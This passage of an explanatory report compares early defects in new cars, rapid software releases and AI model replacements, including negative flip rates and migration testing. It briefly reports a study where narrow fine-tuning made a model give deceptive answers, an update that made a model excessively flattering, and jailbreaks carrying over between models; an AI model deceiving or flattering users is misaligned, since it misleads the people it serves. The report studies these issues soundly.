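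The new models needed fewer repair visits than the continuing ones, even though their owners reported more problems. J.D. Power counts anything an owner finds annoying, including design choices a mechanic can't repair, such as climate controls that are hard to find on a touchscreen or a cupholder too small for a water bottle. Some of these complaints may fade as owners get used to the car, much as pilots learned the A320's automation, but others will last until the design changes.

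New models made up 14% of the industry in 2025, so they raised the average for all cars only from 190 to 192. If every car on sale had been a first-year design, the average would have been 203. This early excess is much smaller than in the replacement model, where a new type starts at ten times its floor.

J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026), based on 78,514 owners, puts the next year's average at 175. It does not separate newly launched models from continuing ones. If the proportion of new models and the gap between the two groups were the same as in 2025, the new models would have averaged about 186, fewer than the continuing models of the year before. A year of general improvement would then have more than offset the extra problems in new models. However, better cupholders contributed most to that improvement, so it has little bearing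 on safety.

Consumer Reports covers a longer period and gives serious faults more weight. It asks its members about faults in the previous 12 months, in up to 20 areas from the engine to the trim, and turns the answers into a score from 1 to 100. Its survey of late 2025 covered about 380,000 vehicles. Consumer Reports (2025) normally predicts a new car's reliability from that model's past three years, but not if the manufacturer has redesigned the model in that time.

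Several redesigned cars in Consumer Reports' *Who Makes the Most Reliable New Cars?* started badly but improved. The Toyota Camry scored 56 in the survey after its redesign and 74 a year later. The Toyota Tacoma pickup, redesigned for 2024, went from below average to above average in one year. Mazda's CX-70 and CX-90 were still unreliable in their second year. Other redesigns did well from the start. The Toyota 4Runner scored well above average, as did the redesigned Toyota Avalon and Lexus ES in an older Consumer Reports survey.

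These examples can't show how large the effect is, because a model chosen for an unusually bad score will tend to score better the next time even if nothing has changed. Comparing the average for all redesigned cars with the average for all others would avoid this problem, but the article doesn't make that comparison. Consumer Reports published a newer ranking on 3 December 2026. According to White (2026), in *The Most Reliable Cars Are*, Toyota and Honda still lead it and three US brands have improved.

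Both organisations sell their findings. J.D. Power sells subscriptions to its 90-day survey, the *U.S. Initial Quality Study (IQS)*, and promotes it as a view of "launch performance", so the company benefits if carmakers worry about launches. It also advertises award licensing to the top brands in its owner satisfaction survey, the *U.S. Automotive Performance, Execution and Layout (APEAL) Study*. Consumer Reports sells memberships and surveys its own members, who may be more alert to faults in new models because they have read its advice to avoid them.

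### Inside one assembly plant

Owner surveys combine cars from a whole model year, but a plant may do most of its learning in the first few weeks. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) could examine those weeks in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* because a large carmaker gave them records from one assembly plant. The records covered hundreds of operations on each of about 190,000 cars built in one production year after a major redesign. A defect was an operation that had gone wrong, and the plant could correct it before the car reached a customer.

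Average defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks and more slowly after that. The exponent *b* of the standard learning curve was roughly 0.3, close to what Wright found for aircraft costs, so each doubling of total output cut defects by about 19%. Defects fell fastest at first because total output doubles quickly when a plant has built only a few cars.

If that curve held from the first car, the first 1% of the year's output, or 1,900 cars, would average about four times as many defects per car as the whole year's output (100^0.3 = 4.0). A survey of the whole model year would include few of those cars' owners, so J.D. Power's 7% gap is compatible with a defect rate that starts high and falls very quickly.

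The plant started with one shift and added a second several weeks later. The second shift had far less experience with the new models, but its defect rate was almost immediately about as low as the first shift's had become. This suggests that the knowledge was held in the plant rather than in the first shift's workers. Training before the second shift began might explain part of its low rate, but absences also had little effect on defects, and the operations that caused trouble on one shift tended to cause trouble on the other.

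Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important in finding problems but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. The plant had systems for measuring and improving each operation. Once a worker noticed that a part was hard to fit, engineers could change the tool or the instructions, and the next worker would benefit without knowing about the problem.

The plant introduced different versions of the car in stages. Workers had to relearn part of the job for each new version, which began with more defects than those already on the line and then improved. Changes in the workforce caused very little disruption by comparison.

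This seems to conflict with the L-1011, where labour hours rose even though Lockheed still had its tools and drawings. But Lockheed never built more than 42 L-1011s in a year, while the car plant at full speed built about that many cars in an hour. With so much repetition, managers can see which operation keeps failing and correct it for everyone. Levitt and colleagues studied only one plant for one year, though, so their results can't show how much of its knowledge the plant would keep after mass layoffs or the next full redesign.

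### New platforms, facelifts and new engines

Carmakers call cars "new" after very different amounts of change. A platform is the structure under the body, including the floor and the mountings for the suspension and engine, and several models may share it. A car on a new platform is the closest equivalent of a new aircraft type. A facelift changes the bumpers, lights, interior or screens but not the structure. A new engine in an old body looks like a small change to a buyer, but it can affect the gearbox, cooling, wiring and control software. The 737 MAX was likewise an older design with new engines.

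Defects can rise out of proportion to the share of new parts in a car, because parts also have to work together. If a carmaker replaces 20% of a car's parts, 36% of all possible pairs include at least one new part (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). A modest number of new parts can therefore create many untested combinations, although most pairs never interact and the 36% figure does not predict the number of defects.

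Comparisons within one company support the idea that bigger changes cause more trouble. Mazda's CX-70 and CX-90 had a new platform, engine and gearbox, and were the company's first models available as plug-in hybrids. Consumer Reports rated every version below average or worse, while Mazda's older models were average or better. Toyota's Tundra pickup got a new platform and new engines for 2022, and its predicted reliability did not reach average until the 2026 model.

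Small changes can also go wrong. The Hyundai Sonata Hybrid and the Ram 1500 pickup both had early problems after updates short of a full redesign. A new touchscreen may bring more complaints than a new floor, though it is a much smaller part of the car. None of the owner surveys measures the share of new parts in each model, so they can't show whether defects rise steadily with that share.

Reusing a part helps only if the part is reliable. Hyundai, Kia and Genesis, which belong to the same group, use a common charging control unit in their electric cars. It had caused problems in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and Kia EV6 for several years, and in the 2025 survey owners of the Genesis GV60 and Hyundai Ioniq 6 reported problems with it too. Once engineers find a repair that works, it can also be used in all the models that share the part.

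### What carmakers do about it

Before sales begin, carmakers assemble complete pilot cars with the tools and workers that will make the cars for sale. These pilot builds reveal parts that don't fit and give workers practice. Production then starts slowly, often on one shift. Carmakers may hold the first cars back for extra inspection and introduce engine options and body styles one at a time.

Whether a slow start to production helps depends on how the plant improves. If engineers need three weeks to correct a fault, building fewer cars in those weeks means fewer cars with the fault. But if the plant improves only by building cars, as a simple learning curve assumes, a slower start prolongs the early period without changing the number of bad cars. In practice, time and output probably both matter, since the plant has to build enough cars to reveal a fault and engineers then need time to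 fix it.

These precautions don't remove the problem, since 16 of the 18 launches in J.D. Power's 2025 survey failed to beat their segment's average. The launches might have been much worse without the precautions, but carmakers have little reason to skip pilot builds for some models just so researchers can compare the results.

The evidence for reusing parts is somewhat better. Toyota, Lexus and Subaru share components between models and make cautious changes, and they took the top three places in the 2025 ranking. But cautious companies may also be better at building cars in other ways, just as the makers' skill could explain the apparent carry-over between jet fighters.

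Carmakers also keep improving a model after it goes on sale, so Consumer Reports expects cars to become more reliable the longer they go without a major update. The Ford Bronco Sport had brake problems in its first few years. Ford said it had improved the system, and owners' reports were good enough for Consumer Reports to recommend the car starting with the 2024 model year. Buyers of the early cars had to live with the fault or wait for a repair.

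### Why recall counts are hard to use

Recalls, in which a carmaker has to repair a safety defect free of charge, seem to measure danger better than complaints about features such as cupholders. But recall totals are hard to compare across model years, because older cars have had more time to be recalled. Suppose every model year has one recall every two years, whatever its design. By 2026, a 2020 car will have had three recalls and a 2024 car only one. Someone comparing these totals could wrongly blame a redesign in 2020 for the difference.

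Counting only the recalls in each car's first three years, for example, would remove that bias, but others would remain. If engineers discover in the third year of production that a part has been faulty since the redesign, the recall covers all three model years and counts equally against each, which hides any early peak in defects. A fair analysis would need both the date the faulty part entered production and the date of the recall.

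Data on the timing of recalls take work to assemble. When Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) built a US dataset, a senior official at the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told them that the agency did not have the information in a form it could analyse. Recall dates are also a poor guide to when a fault appeared. Roddel (2021) describes University of Notre Dame research that found carmakers delay recalls and announce them soon after a competitor's, when the damage to their share price is smaller.

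Some of the worst defects appear only after years of use. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, until some exploded and sprayed metal at the cars' occupants. More than a dozen carmakers had fitted them, and the recalls covered tens of millions of cars. As with the Comet's metal fatigue, the danger grew with age, so a survey of three-month-old cars could not have detected it.

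Even ordinary faults continue to appear after the first year. J.D. Power (2026) counted 204 problems per 100 cars after three years of ownership, the highest figure since it revised its study in 2022. Prominent problems included faulty screens and unreliable software updates.

The car data therefore support the idea of an early hump, with far larger samples than aircraft can provide, and the plant records show the hump shrinking within weeks. But most of these defects are nuisances or mistakes that the factory can catch, so they are better evidence of how often a new AI model will frustrate its users than of how often it will cause serious harm.

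## Whether frequent small software releases make systems more or less reliable

A software company can release a change the day its engineers finish it, whereas carmakers save most changes for a redesign every few years. Many engineers believe that releasing often makes software more reliable, provided each release is small. If the same is true of AI models, replacing them often could make them safer.

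### Twelve small releases or one large one

A small release contains few changes, so when something breaks, engineers have few possible causes to check and can undo the release without losing much else. Frequent releases also get improvements to users sooner. Baker (2011), in *Rapid Release Process*, recalled that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sometimes had new features ready for nearly a year before it could deliver them. Missing a deadline matters less too. According to *Rapid releases and security*, Firefox developers felt less pressure to rush in half-finished features when releases came every six weeks.

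On the other hand, any change can break something that worked. Frequent releases leave testers less time for each one, and users never keep a version long enough to learn its faults. Baker acknowledged that some companies found Firefox's new pace hard to manage and that add-on compatibility was a problem.

If developers make 120 changes in a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a failure, one annual release would cause 1.2 failures on average. Twelve monthly releases of ten changes would cause an average of 0.1 each, which also adds up to 1.2. If failures are proportional to the size of a release, splitting it up spreads the failures out but does not prevent any.

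Failures grow faster than that if changes can also conflict with each other. A release with *n* changes contains *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, so the annual release has 7,140 pairs and the monthly releases have 45 each, or 540 in total. The table is based on the assumptions that each pair has a 0.02% chance of conflict and that each release, whatever its size, causes 0.05 failures through mistakes in packaging or installation.

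| Expected failures in a year | One release of 120 changes | Twelve releases of 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in single changes | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Conflicts between changes | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistakes in the release process | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Total | 2.68 | 1.91 |

Small releases do better here, but they would lose their advantage if each release caused more than 0.12 failures of its own. This is why companies that release often work hard to automate their releases.

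The calculation also favors small releases, because all 120 changes still end up in the same product and December's changes have to work with January's. The 6,600 pairs that fall in different releases are harmless only if developers notice the conflicts while building on the earlier changes.

Smaller releases have other advantages that don't depend on the number of failures. Engineers can find a faulty change by undoing half of the suspects at a time, which takes up to seven tests with 120 changes and up to four with ten. A finished fix waits six months on average for an annual release and about two weeks for a monthly one. Such delays could double the average accident rate in the earlier model of replacement.

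### Firefox before and after 2011

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a major version of Firefox every six weeks instead of about once a year. According to *Rapidity* (2011), Mozilla's blog post about the change, small and frequent releases improve quality. Khomh, Adams and colleagues tested this claim in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), using crash reports that users' computers sent to Mozilla in 2010 and 2011.

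The researchers found no significant difference in the number of crashes per day or in the number of crash-related bugs that people reported per day. But when Firefox crashed, it crashed sooner, after a median of 360 seconds of use compared with 660 before the change. Developers fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but fixed a smaller share. They fixed at least half of the reported bugs in almost every version on the old schedule, but in no version on the new one. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that the harder bugs now got pushed to later releases.

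The earlier crashes are not clear evidence against rapid releases. One of the two Mozilla engineers who commented on the findings said crashes began coming earlier around the time of Firefox 4, the last major version on the old schedule, probably because of other changes in that version. The results on bug fixing may partly reflect timing. The newest versions had been out only briefly when the data ended, so a bug that would take 50 days to fix could still have been open.

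The lack of a difference in crashes is weak evidence too. Khomh and colleagues counted crashes per day rather than per user or per hour of browsing, so the result doesn't show that each user's risk stayed the same. Also, 23 of the 25 versions on the old schedule were minor updates, which Mozilla released about every four weeks, mostly to fix bugs. The study therefore mostly compares frequent releases that repair a settled design with frequent releases that also add features. That comparison is still useful for thinking about AI models, because someone who declines a new model can often keep an old one while the developer repairs the software around it.

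Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but it tested new code for about 18 weeks, in a series of test versions that each had a larger audience than the last. One of the engineers said that rapid releases would have been impossible without the volunteers who used these test versions, including 1.2 million users of the final one. The engineer also advised small projects to consider whether they could get enough testing.

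Even so, some kinds of testing shrank. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, 2013) examined manual testing and found that the number of testers fell from more than a thousand to about thirty. They ran a narrower range of tests on fewer kinds of computer, but tested those more thoroughly.

Faster releases didn't necessarily deliver fixes sooner. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found that Firefox prioritized fixes finished in the current cycle under rapid releases, whereas it had prioritized the backlog under traditional ones. With rapid releases, a fix that missed its release could therefore keep waiting while newer fixes shipped.

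Users did at least move to new versions sooner. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues estimated this in their original study, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, from each version's share of crash reports. Firefox 4 took nine weeks after its release to account for half of the reports, while Firefox 7 took only four. Nearly a fifth of users stayed on old versions for a long time, many of them in companies that could not test their own systems fast enough. Mozilla created an edition for them that received security fixes but no new features for about a year.

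### What software teams report

Firefox is only one product, and the broadest evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software professionals most years. It asks how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure that needs immediate repair, and how long recovery takes. DORA has generally found that teams that release more often also have a smaller share of failed releases and recover faster.

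The 2024 survey only partly fits this pattern. The best-performing group released several times a day and reported that 5% of releases failed, while the lowest-performing group released less than once a month and reported that 40% failed. But the group that released between once a day and once a week reported a 20% failure rate, twice that of the group that released between once a week and once a month.

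DORA has also surveyed the use of AI tools for writing software. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in the speed of delivery and a 7.2% fall in its stability. DORA suggested that AI led to larger releases by making it easy to write more code at once. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. These results are consistent with the idea that reliability depends on the size of releases as well as their frequency.

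However, the failure rate per release is biased in favor of frequent releases. If a team goes from one release a year, which fails, to twelve, of which two fail, its failure rate drops from 100% to 17%, but its users experience twice as many failures. The users are worse off unless the failures are also much smaller or shorter.

Surveys also can't show that frequent releases cause reliability, because skilled teams with good automatic tests can safely release often. Respondents estimate their own results, too, and can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. Afterwards the programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

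At the bank ING, where 611 teams released software at different speeds, van Deursen, Gousios and their co-authors surveyed 461 people and checked their answers against two years of data on code quality and one year of data on delays. Rapid releases were late more often than slower ones, but their delays were shorter. The teams may also have differed in ways other than release speed, which limits the comparison.

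### Old code, new code and attackers

Security is different because a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit, usually does no harm until somebody finds it. Attackers need time to learn how a product works, so a new version could be safer from attack at first even if it has more faults.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traced the origin of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Code written before the study began contained 62% of them and made up 61% of the final version, so its share of the vulnerabilities was roughly proportional to its size. Reports of vulnerabilities in that older code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

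This decline supports reliability growth, but it was slow. Half of the reported vulnerabilities in the original code took more than two and a half years to find. Rescorla, in the earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates, but they could not measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports could mean that fewer people were looking. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become more secure over time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

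In a rough comparison using Ozment and Schechter's figures, new code was apparently only slightly worse than the original code, which had already been through an extensive security audit. Code that developers added or changed in the next seven versions had 6.2 reported vulnerabilities per million lines within four years of its release, while the original code had 5.8 in the first four years of the study. The real gap was probably larger, because the count of new lines included some old files that developers had only renamed and slightly altered.

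In the same data, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the number of lines changed in a version and the number of vulnerabilities it introduced. But they compared only eight versions, too few to rule out a strong relationship, so the data don't show whether failures grow in proportion to the size of a change or faster.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), a study of 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, is the best-known evidence that new software has some protection. In 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first known vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. Clark and colleagues call this early period the honeymoon and attribute it to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release.

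The effect is smaller than it first seems. If people found vulnerabilities at random at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one in half of all releases, so the observed share is 12 percentage points above chance. Some releases also had no honeymoon, because they came out with a vulnerability that was already public. Once Clark and colleagues included these, the first interval was typically no longer than the second.

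In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions. Attackers, like users, can therefore apply their experience with one version to the next, and they benefit when developers reuse old code.

Clark, Collis and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Moving Targets*, using Mozilla's rapid and slow editions of Firefox over the same period. About 10% of the rapid edition's code changed every six weeks. The slow edition had 420 known vulnerabilities, and the rapid edition had the same 420 and 45 more. Clark and colleagues conclude that rapid releases did not make Firefox demonstrably more vulnerable, and that attackers had to keep relearning the software as it changed.

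The small difference is reassuring, but the evidence for attackers' relearning is weaker. People had only six weeks to find vulnerabilities in each new version while it was current, compared with years for the old code, so most discoveries would be in old code even if attackers learned nothing. People found 41.5% of the known vulnerabilities that began in the rapid edition's new code within those six weeks. This is a large share for such a short time, though it excludes any vulnerabilities still undiscovered when the study ended. Across all of Firefox, the average number of vulnerabilities disclosed every six weeks rose from 22 before the schedule change to 30 after it.

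A honeymoon also protects only against attackers, because they have to study a product before they can exploit it. A new version could therefore be safer from deliberate misuse and still fail by accident more often in ordinary work.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

OpenAI replaces its flagship models less often than Mozilla released new versions of Firefox. More importantly, Mozilla's developers could read every line of code that differed between two versions. A newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in nearly all of its weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how its behaviour will change. Developers can give both models the same tasks and compare the answers, but this shows how the models differ only on those tasks.

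A small amount of training can also change a model's behaviour substantially. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Keeping releases small is hard because neither the number of training examples nor the number of altered weights reliably indicates how much behaviour will change.

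Reversal is easier, as long as the developer keeps the old model available. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later, but had to withdraw the whole update. OpenAI said afterwards that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination, like the conflicting changes in the table above. Engineers cannot undo half of the changes in a trained model to find the cause. They would have to retrain the model without some of the changes, which is much slower and more expensive than removing lines of code.

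A developer can also introduce a new model gradually, sending it a small share of requests at first and more as confidence grows, much as Mozilla tested Firefox on successively larger groups. This limits the harm from common faults but does little about rare ones, which may not appear until most people have switched.

The argument for small releases applies best to the software around the model. Engineers can inspect, test and undo changes to the model's instructions, filters and tools one at a time. They could also release these changes a few weeks before or after a new model, which would make the cause of a failure easier to find.

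New models might also set attackers back. Jailbreaks, instructions that get a model to ignore its restrictions, may work on one model but fail on its replacement. But researchers have found that some attacks developed on one model also work on others, so attackers can probably still use some of what they learned. Any honeymoon may also be shorter than in the software that Clark and colleagues studied, because attackers can now use AI models to write and test thousands of jailbreaks on the day a new model comes out.

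## What is lost and gained when one AI model replaces another

To see what a new model changes, researchers put the same questions to it and its predecessor. When the old model was right and the new one is wrong, that is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that its replacement gets wrong:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

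Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 tasks rises from 80% to 88%, with a negative flip rate of 5%. The old model got 800 tasks right, and the new one fails 5% of those, or 40, which leaves 760. To reach 880, it must also get right 120 of the 200 tasks that the old model failed. It gains three tasks for every one it loses, so the new model is the better choice for anyone choosing one for the first time.

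A business with a working product is in a different position, because it probably built the product around tasks that the old model did well. If the old model gets 98% of the product's tasks right, and the new one loses 5% of those and fixes 60% of the failures, as in the example, accuracy falls to 94.3%. At these rates, the new model is worse wherever the old one was right more than about 92% of the time. The new model may lose a smaller share of tasks that the old one handled so reliably, which would raise that threshold. Still, customers who have had correct invoices for a year will notice a wrong one, and they may never have tried the tasks that only the new model can do.

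Sijie Yan and colleagues defined negative flips for image classifiers in 2021, and Yuqing Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models the same year. The problem drew much wider attention in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some abilities seemed to get much worse and others better. In the most striking result, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

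That test included only primes. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so a change in the usual guess could explain the entire drop. Chen and colleagues later reported a smaller drop, from 84% to 51%, on a test of telling primes from composites. If half of the numbers were prime, guessing "prime" every time would score only 50%, so the March version may have had some real ability to tell them apart.

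Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, but concluded that people needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. This is still a loss for a business until it rewrites its existing prompts.

### Flips in small open models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) contains the widest set of measurements. It compares six pairs of old and new models on six tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Anyone can download these models, which have 7 to 9 billion weights and are small by current standards. Sheng and Lu treated the Llama 2 and Llama 3 pair separately because the new model was so much stronger. The table shows how the other five pairs did on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions.

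| Update | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: negative flip rate | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +3.1 | 2.6% | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8 | 8.1% | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +12.7 | 23.6% | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +9.2 | 4.2% | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +35.6 | 4.9% | +14.2 | 24.7% |

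The gain in accuracy poorly predicts how many correct answers a model loses. Mistral improved by 12.7 points on school maths but lost almost a quarter of its correct answers, while Gemma improved by far more and lost about a twentieth. The highest rate of loss in the study was 55.2%, for Mistral on a harder maths test, where the old version had got only 449 problems right and the new one failed 248 of them.

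Some of these losses are probably due to chance. If two models guess at random among four options, the second will on average miss 75% of the questions the first got right, even though neither model is better than the other. High flip rates on tests that a model mostly fails are therefore weak evidence about a product that works.

Sheng and Lu mainly asked whether anything could warn users which answers would flip. Low confidence in the new model's answer was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and school maths. On harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text helped more often. But no signal was best for every task or update, and combining signals rarely helped.

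Even the good signals worked much less well without an answer key. When Sheng and Lu tested only the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right, confidence could identify the flipped answer, given one flipped and one preserved answer, 82–85% of the time. Without that restriction, the figure was 59–63%, where 50% is chance. The restriction can't be applied in a live product, because nobody knows in advance which of the old model's answers were right.

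The study used one answer per question from each model, left Qwen 3's reasoning mode off, and based some of its programming results on only 10 flips. One answer can mislead because a model may answer the same question differently next time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but the new version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable.

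### The same update under two prompts

Search companies and researchers increasingly use AI models instead of human graders for work such as scoring how relevant a passage is to a search query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (October 2026) tested how this work changes when the model is replaced but the prompt stays the same. They used two prompts. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly, and with EXAM, it first checks the passage against a list of questions.

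Yu and colleagues report a loss of 28.0% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. They describe the first figure as a share of the judgements GPT-4o mini got right, but that does not fit their accuracy figures. Accuracy under UMBRELA fell 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, and losing 28% of the correct judgements could account for only 16 of those points. Both percentages must be shares of all judgements. On that reading, GPT-5 mini got wrong about 48% of the judgements GPT-4o mini had got right under UMBRELA, and about 25% under EXAM.

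The EXAM result is more worrying for customers who look only at average accuracy. Under that prompt it rose from about 45% to 49%, so they would have approved the switch.

Other updates did much less damage. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash came out within months of each other, and the loss between them under UMBRELA was 2.3% of all judgements, or about 5% of the correct ones. This fits the argument for small releases, but the study covers only one kind of task and two prompts, and both GPT models are the cheap versions in their families. A prompt written for the new model might also recover some of the lost judgements.

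### Flips in flagship models

The best evidence on flagship models comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the chance of a correct answer changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, this rule produced almost no false alarms.

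Each cell gives the change in average accuracy in points, then the shares of questions that became reliably better and reliably worse.

| Test | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 directly to 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 (8.2% / 5.0%) | +1.4 (7.6% / 4.4%) | +3.8 (10.8% / 4.8%) |
| Olympiad maths | +7.3 (17.0% / 6.0%) | −4.1 (9.0% / 15.0%) | +3.2 (10.0% / 5.0%) |
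| Following instructions | +1.9 (11.3% / 8.3%) | −3.9 (6.7% / 13.3%) | −2.0 (10.7% / 13.3%) |

Every update made the model reliably worse at something, even when it raised the average. These percentages are shares of all questions, so the share of previously correct answers at risk is higher.

The maths results also bear on how often to switch models. A customer who took both updates would have seen results get worse on 6% of the problems with GPT-5.5, then on 15% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%, because many of the losses in the second update cancelled gains from the first. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had far fewer changes to deal with, but would have missed its better results until the second update.

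Part of the decline in following instructions came from formatting. The score fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when the marking program ignored small differences in layout. A person reading the replies would hardly notice these differences, but software that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar failures in a small manual test of Claude models, where one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another wrapped its output in extra data.

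Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models scored neither very high nor very low, so reliable losses are probably rarer in routine work. They also studied a single developer, which has since released GPT-6.2, and they measured wrong answers to exam questions rather than accidents. Flips in how a model handles dangerous requests could matter far more, even if they were much rarer.

### Ways to keep what worked, and their costs

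A developer can train the new model to agree with the old one. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for errors, and the developer adds a penalty for departing from the old model where it was right:

total penalty = errors + *w* × disagreement with the old model's correct answers

A larger *w* preserves more of the old answers but leaves the new model less freedom to improve. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that Xie and colleagues began with a fixed limit on the negative flip rate and approximated it with a term of this kind.

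Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, tested several such methods on image classifiers that had to learn new categories. They found that a new model trained without these methods misclassified about 12% of the images that the old one had classified correctly, and that their own method cut this to about 8%. One version of their method left the overall error rate almost unchanged at 32.8%, while another raised it from 32.9% to 34.1%. Each of these images has one correct label, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer for the new model to preserve. Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces flips, but the developer must run all of them for every request.

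An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to make an updated model behave more like the old one. Cacioli cites a 2024 study by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues in which an adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%. Most of the flips remained even in the best case, and someone would have to train and test a new adapter after each update. Customers who can use a model only through the developer's service usually can't add an adapter themselves.

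Those customers could instead send risky requests to the old model, for as long as it is available. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three cases. Among their comparisons between versions, only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a programming test with at most 164. Using the old model repairs some flips but also gives up the new model's improvements on those requests. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so the method would probably do worse in a real product. Customers would also have to pay for two models, and commercial services don't usually reveal all the internal measurements that some of the signals need.

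Regression tests are more practical. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that a company keep a fixed set of important tasks and past failures and rerun it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change significantly. A customer can build this set without the developer's help and carry it over from one model to the next.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work replacing a model takes. The researchers' company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They began with 11 candidate models and 451 test questions, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how far they could trust automatic grading. They dropped two models that could not keep to the required output format. They also tested five rewritten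 prompts for one of the finalists and found no clear overall improvement, so the old prompt had carried over fairly well.

Only 51 of the questions came from Verint's own customer-service documents. A random sample of 51 requests has about a 60% chance of including no examples of a request type that makes up 1% of traffic. Casey and colleagues also compared the models' rates of correct answers, which could stay the same despite many negative flips if there were equally many gains.

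A test that compares individual answers avoids this problem but has to ask each question several times. When Xu and Wu drew one reply per model at random, they saw 175 answers go from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and the draws missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. Asking 900 questions fifty times each takes 45,000 replies per model, although Cacioli estimates that three repetitions would be enough for fairly consistent scores.

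Many developers may not test at all. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move software off models due for retirement. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 11% of the changes added code that checks results. Some developers will have tested without saying so. On closer inspection, only about 62% of the changes were real migrations. Most of the developers just replaced one model name with another, which leaves their users to discover the flips.

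## What users carry over from the old system

People who find that a new model gets old tasks wrong also have to change their habits. Someone who stopped checking invoices because the old model always got them right will probably not check the new model's invoices either. Most habits from an old system still work on its replacement. Psychologists call it negative transfer when an old habit causes errors instead.

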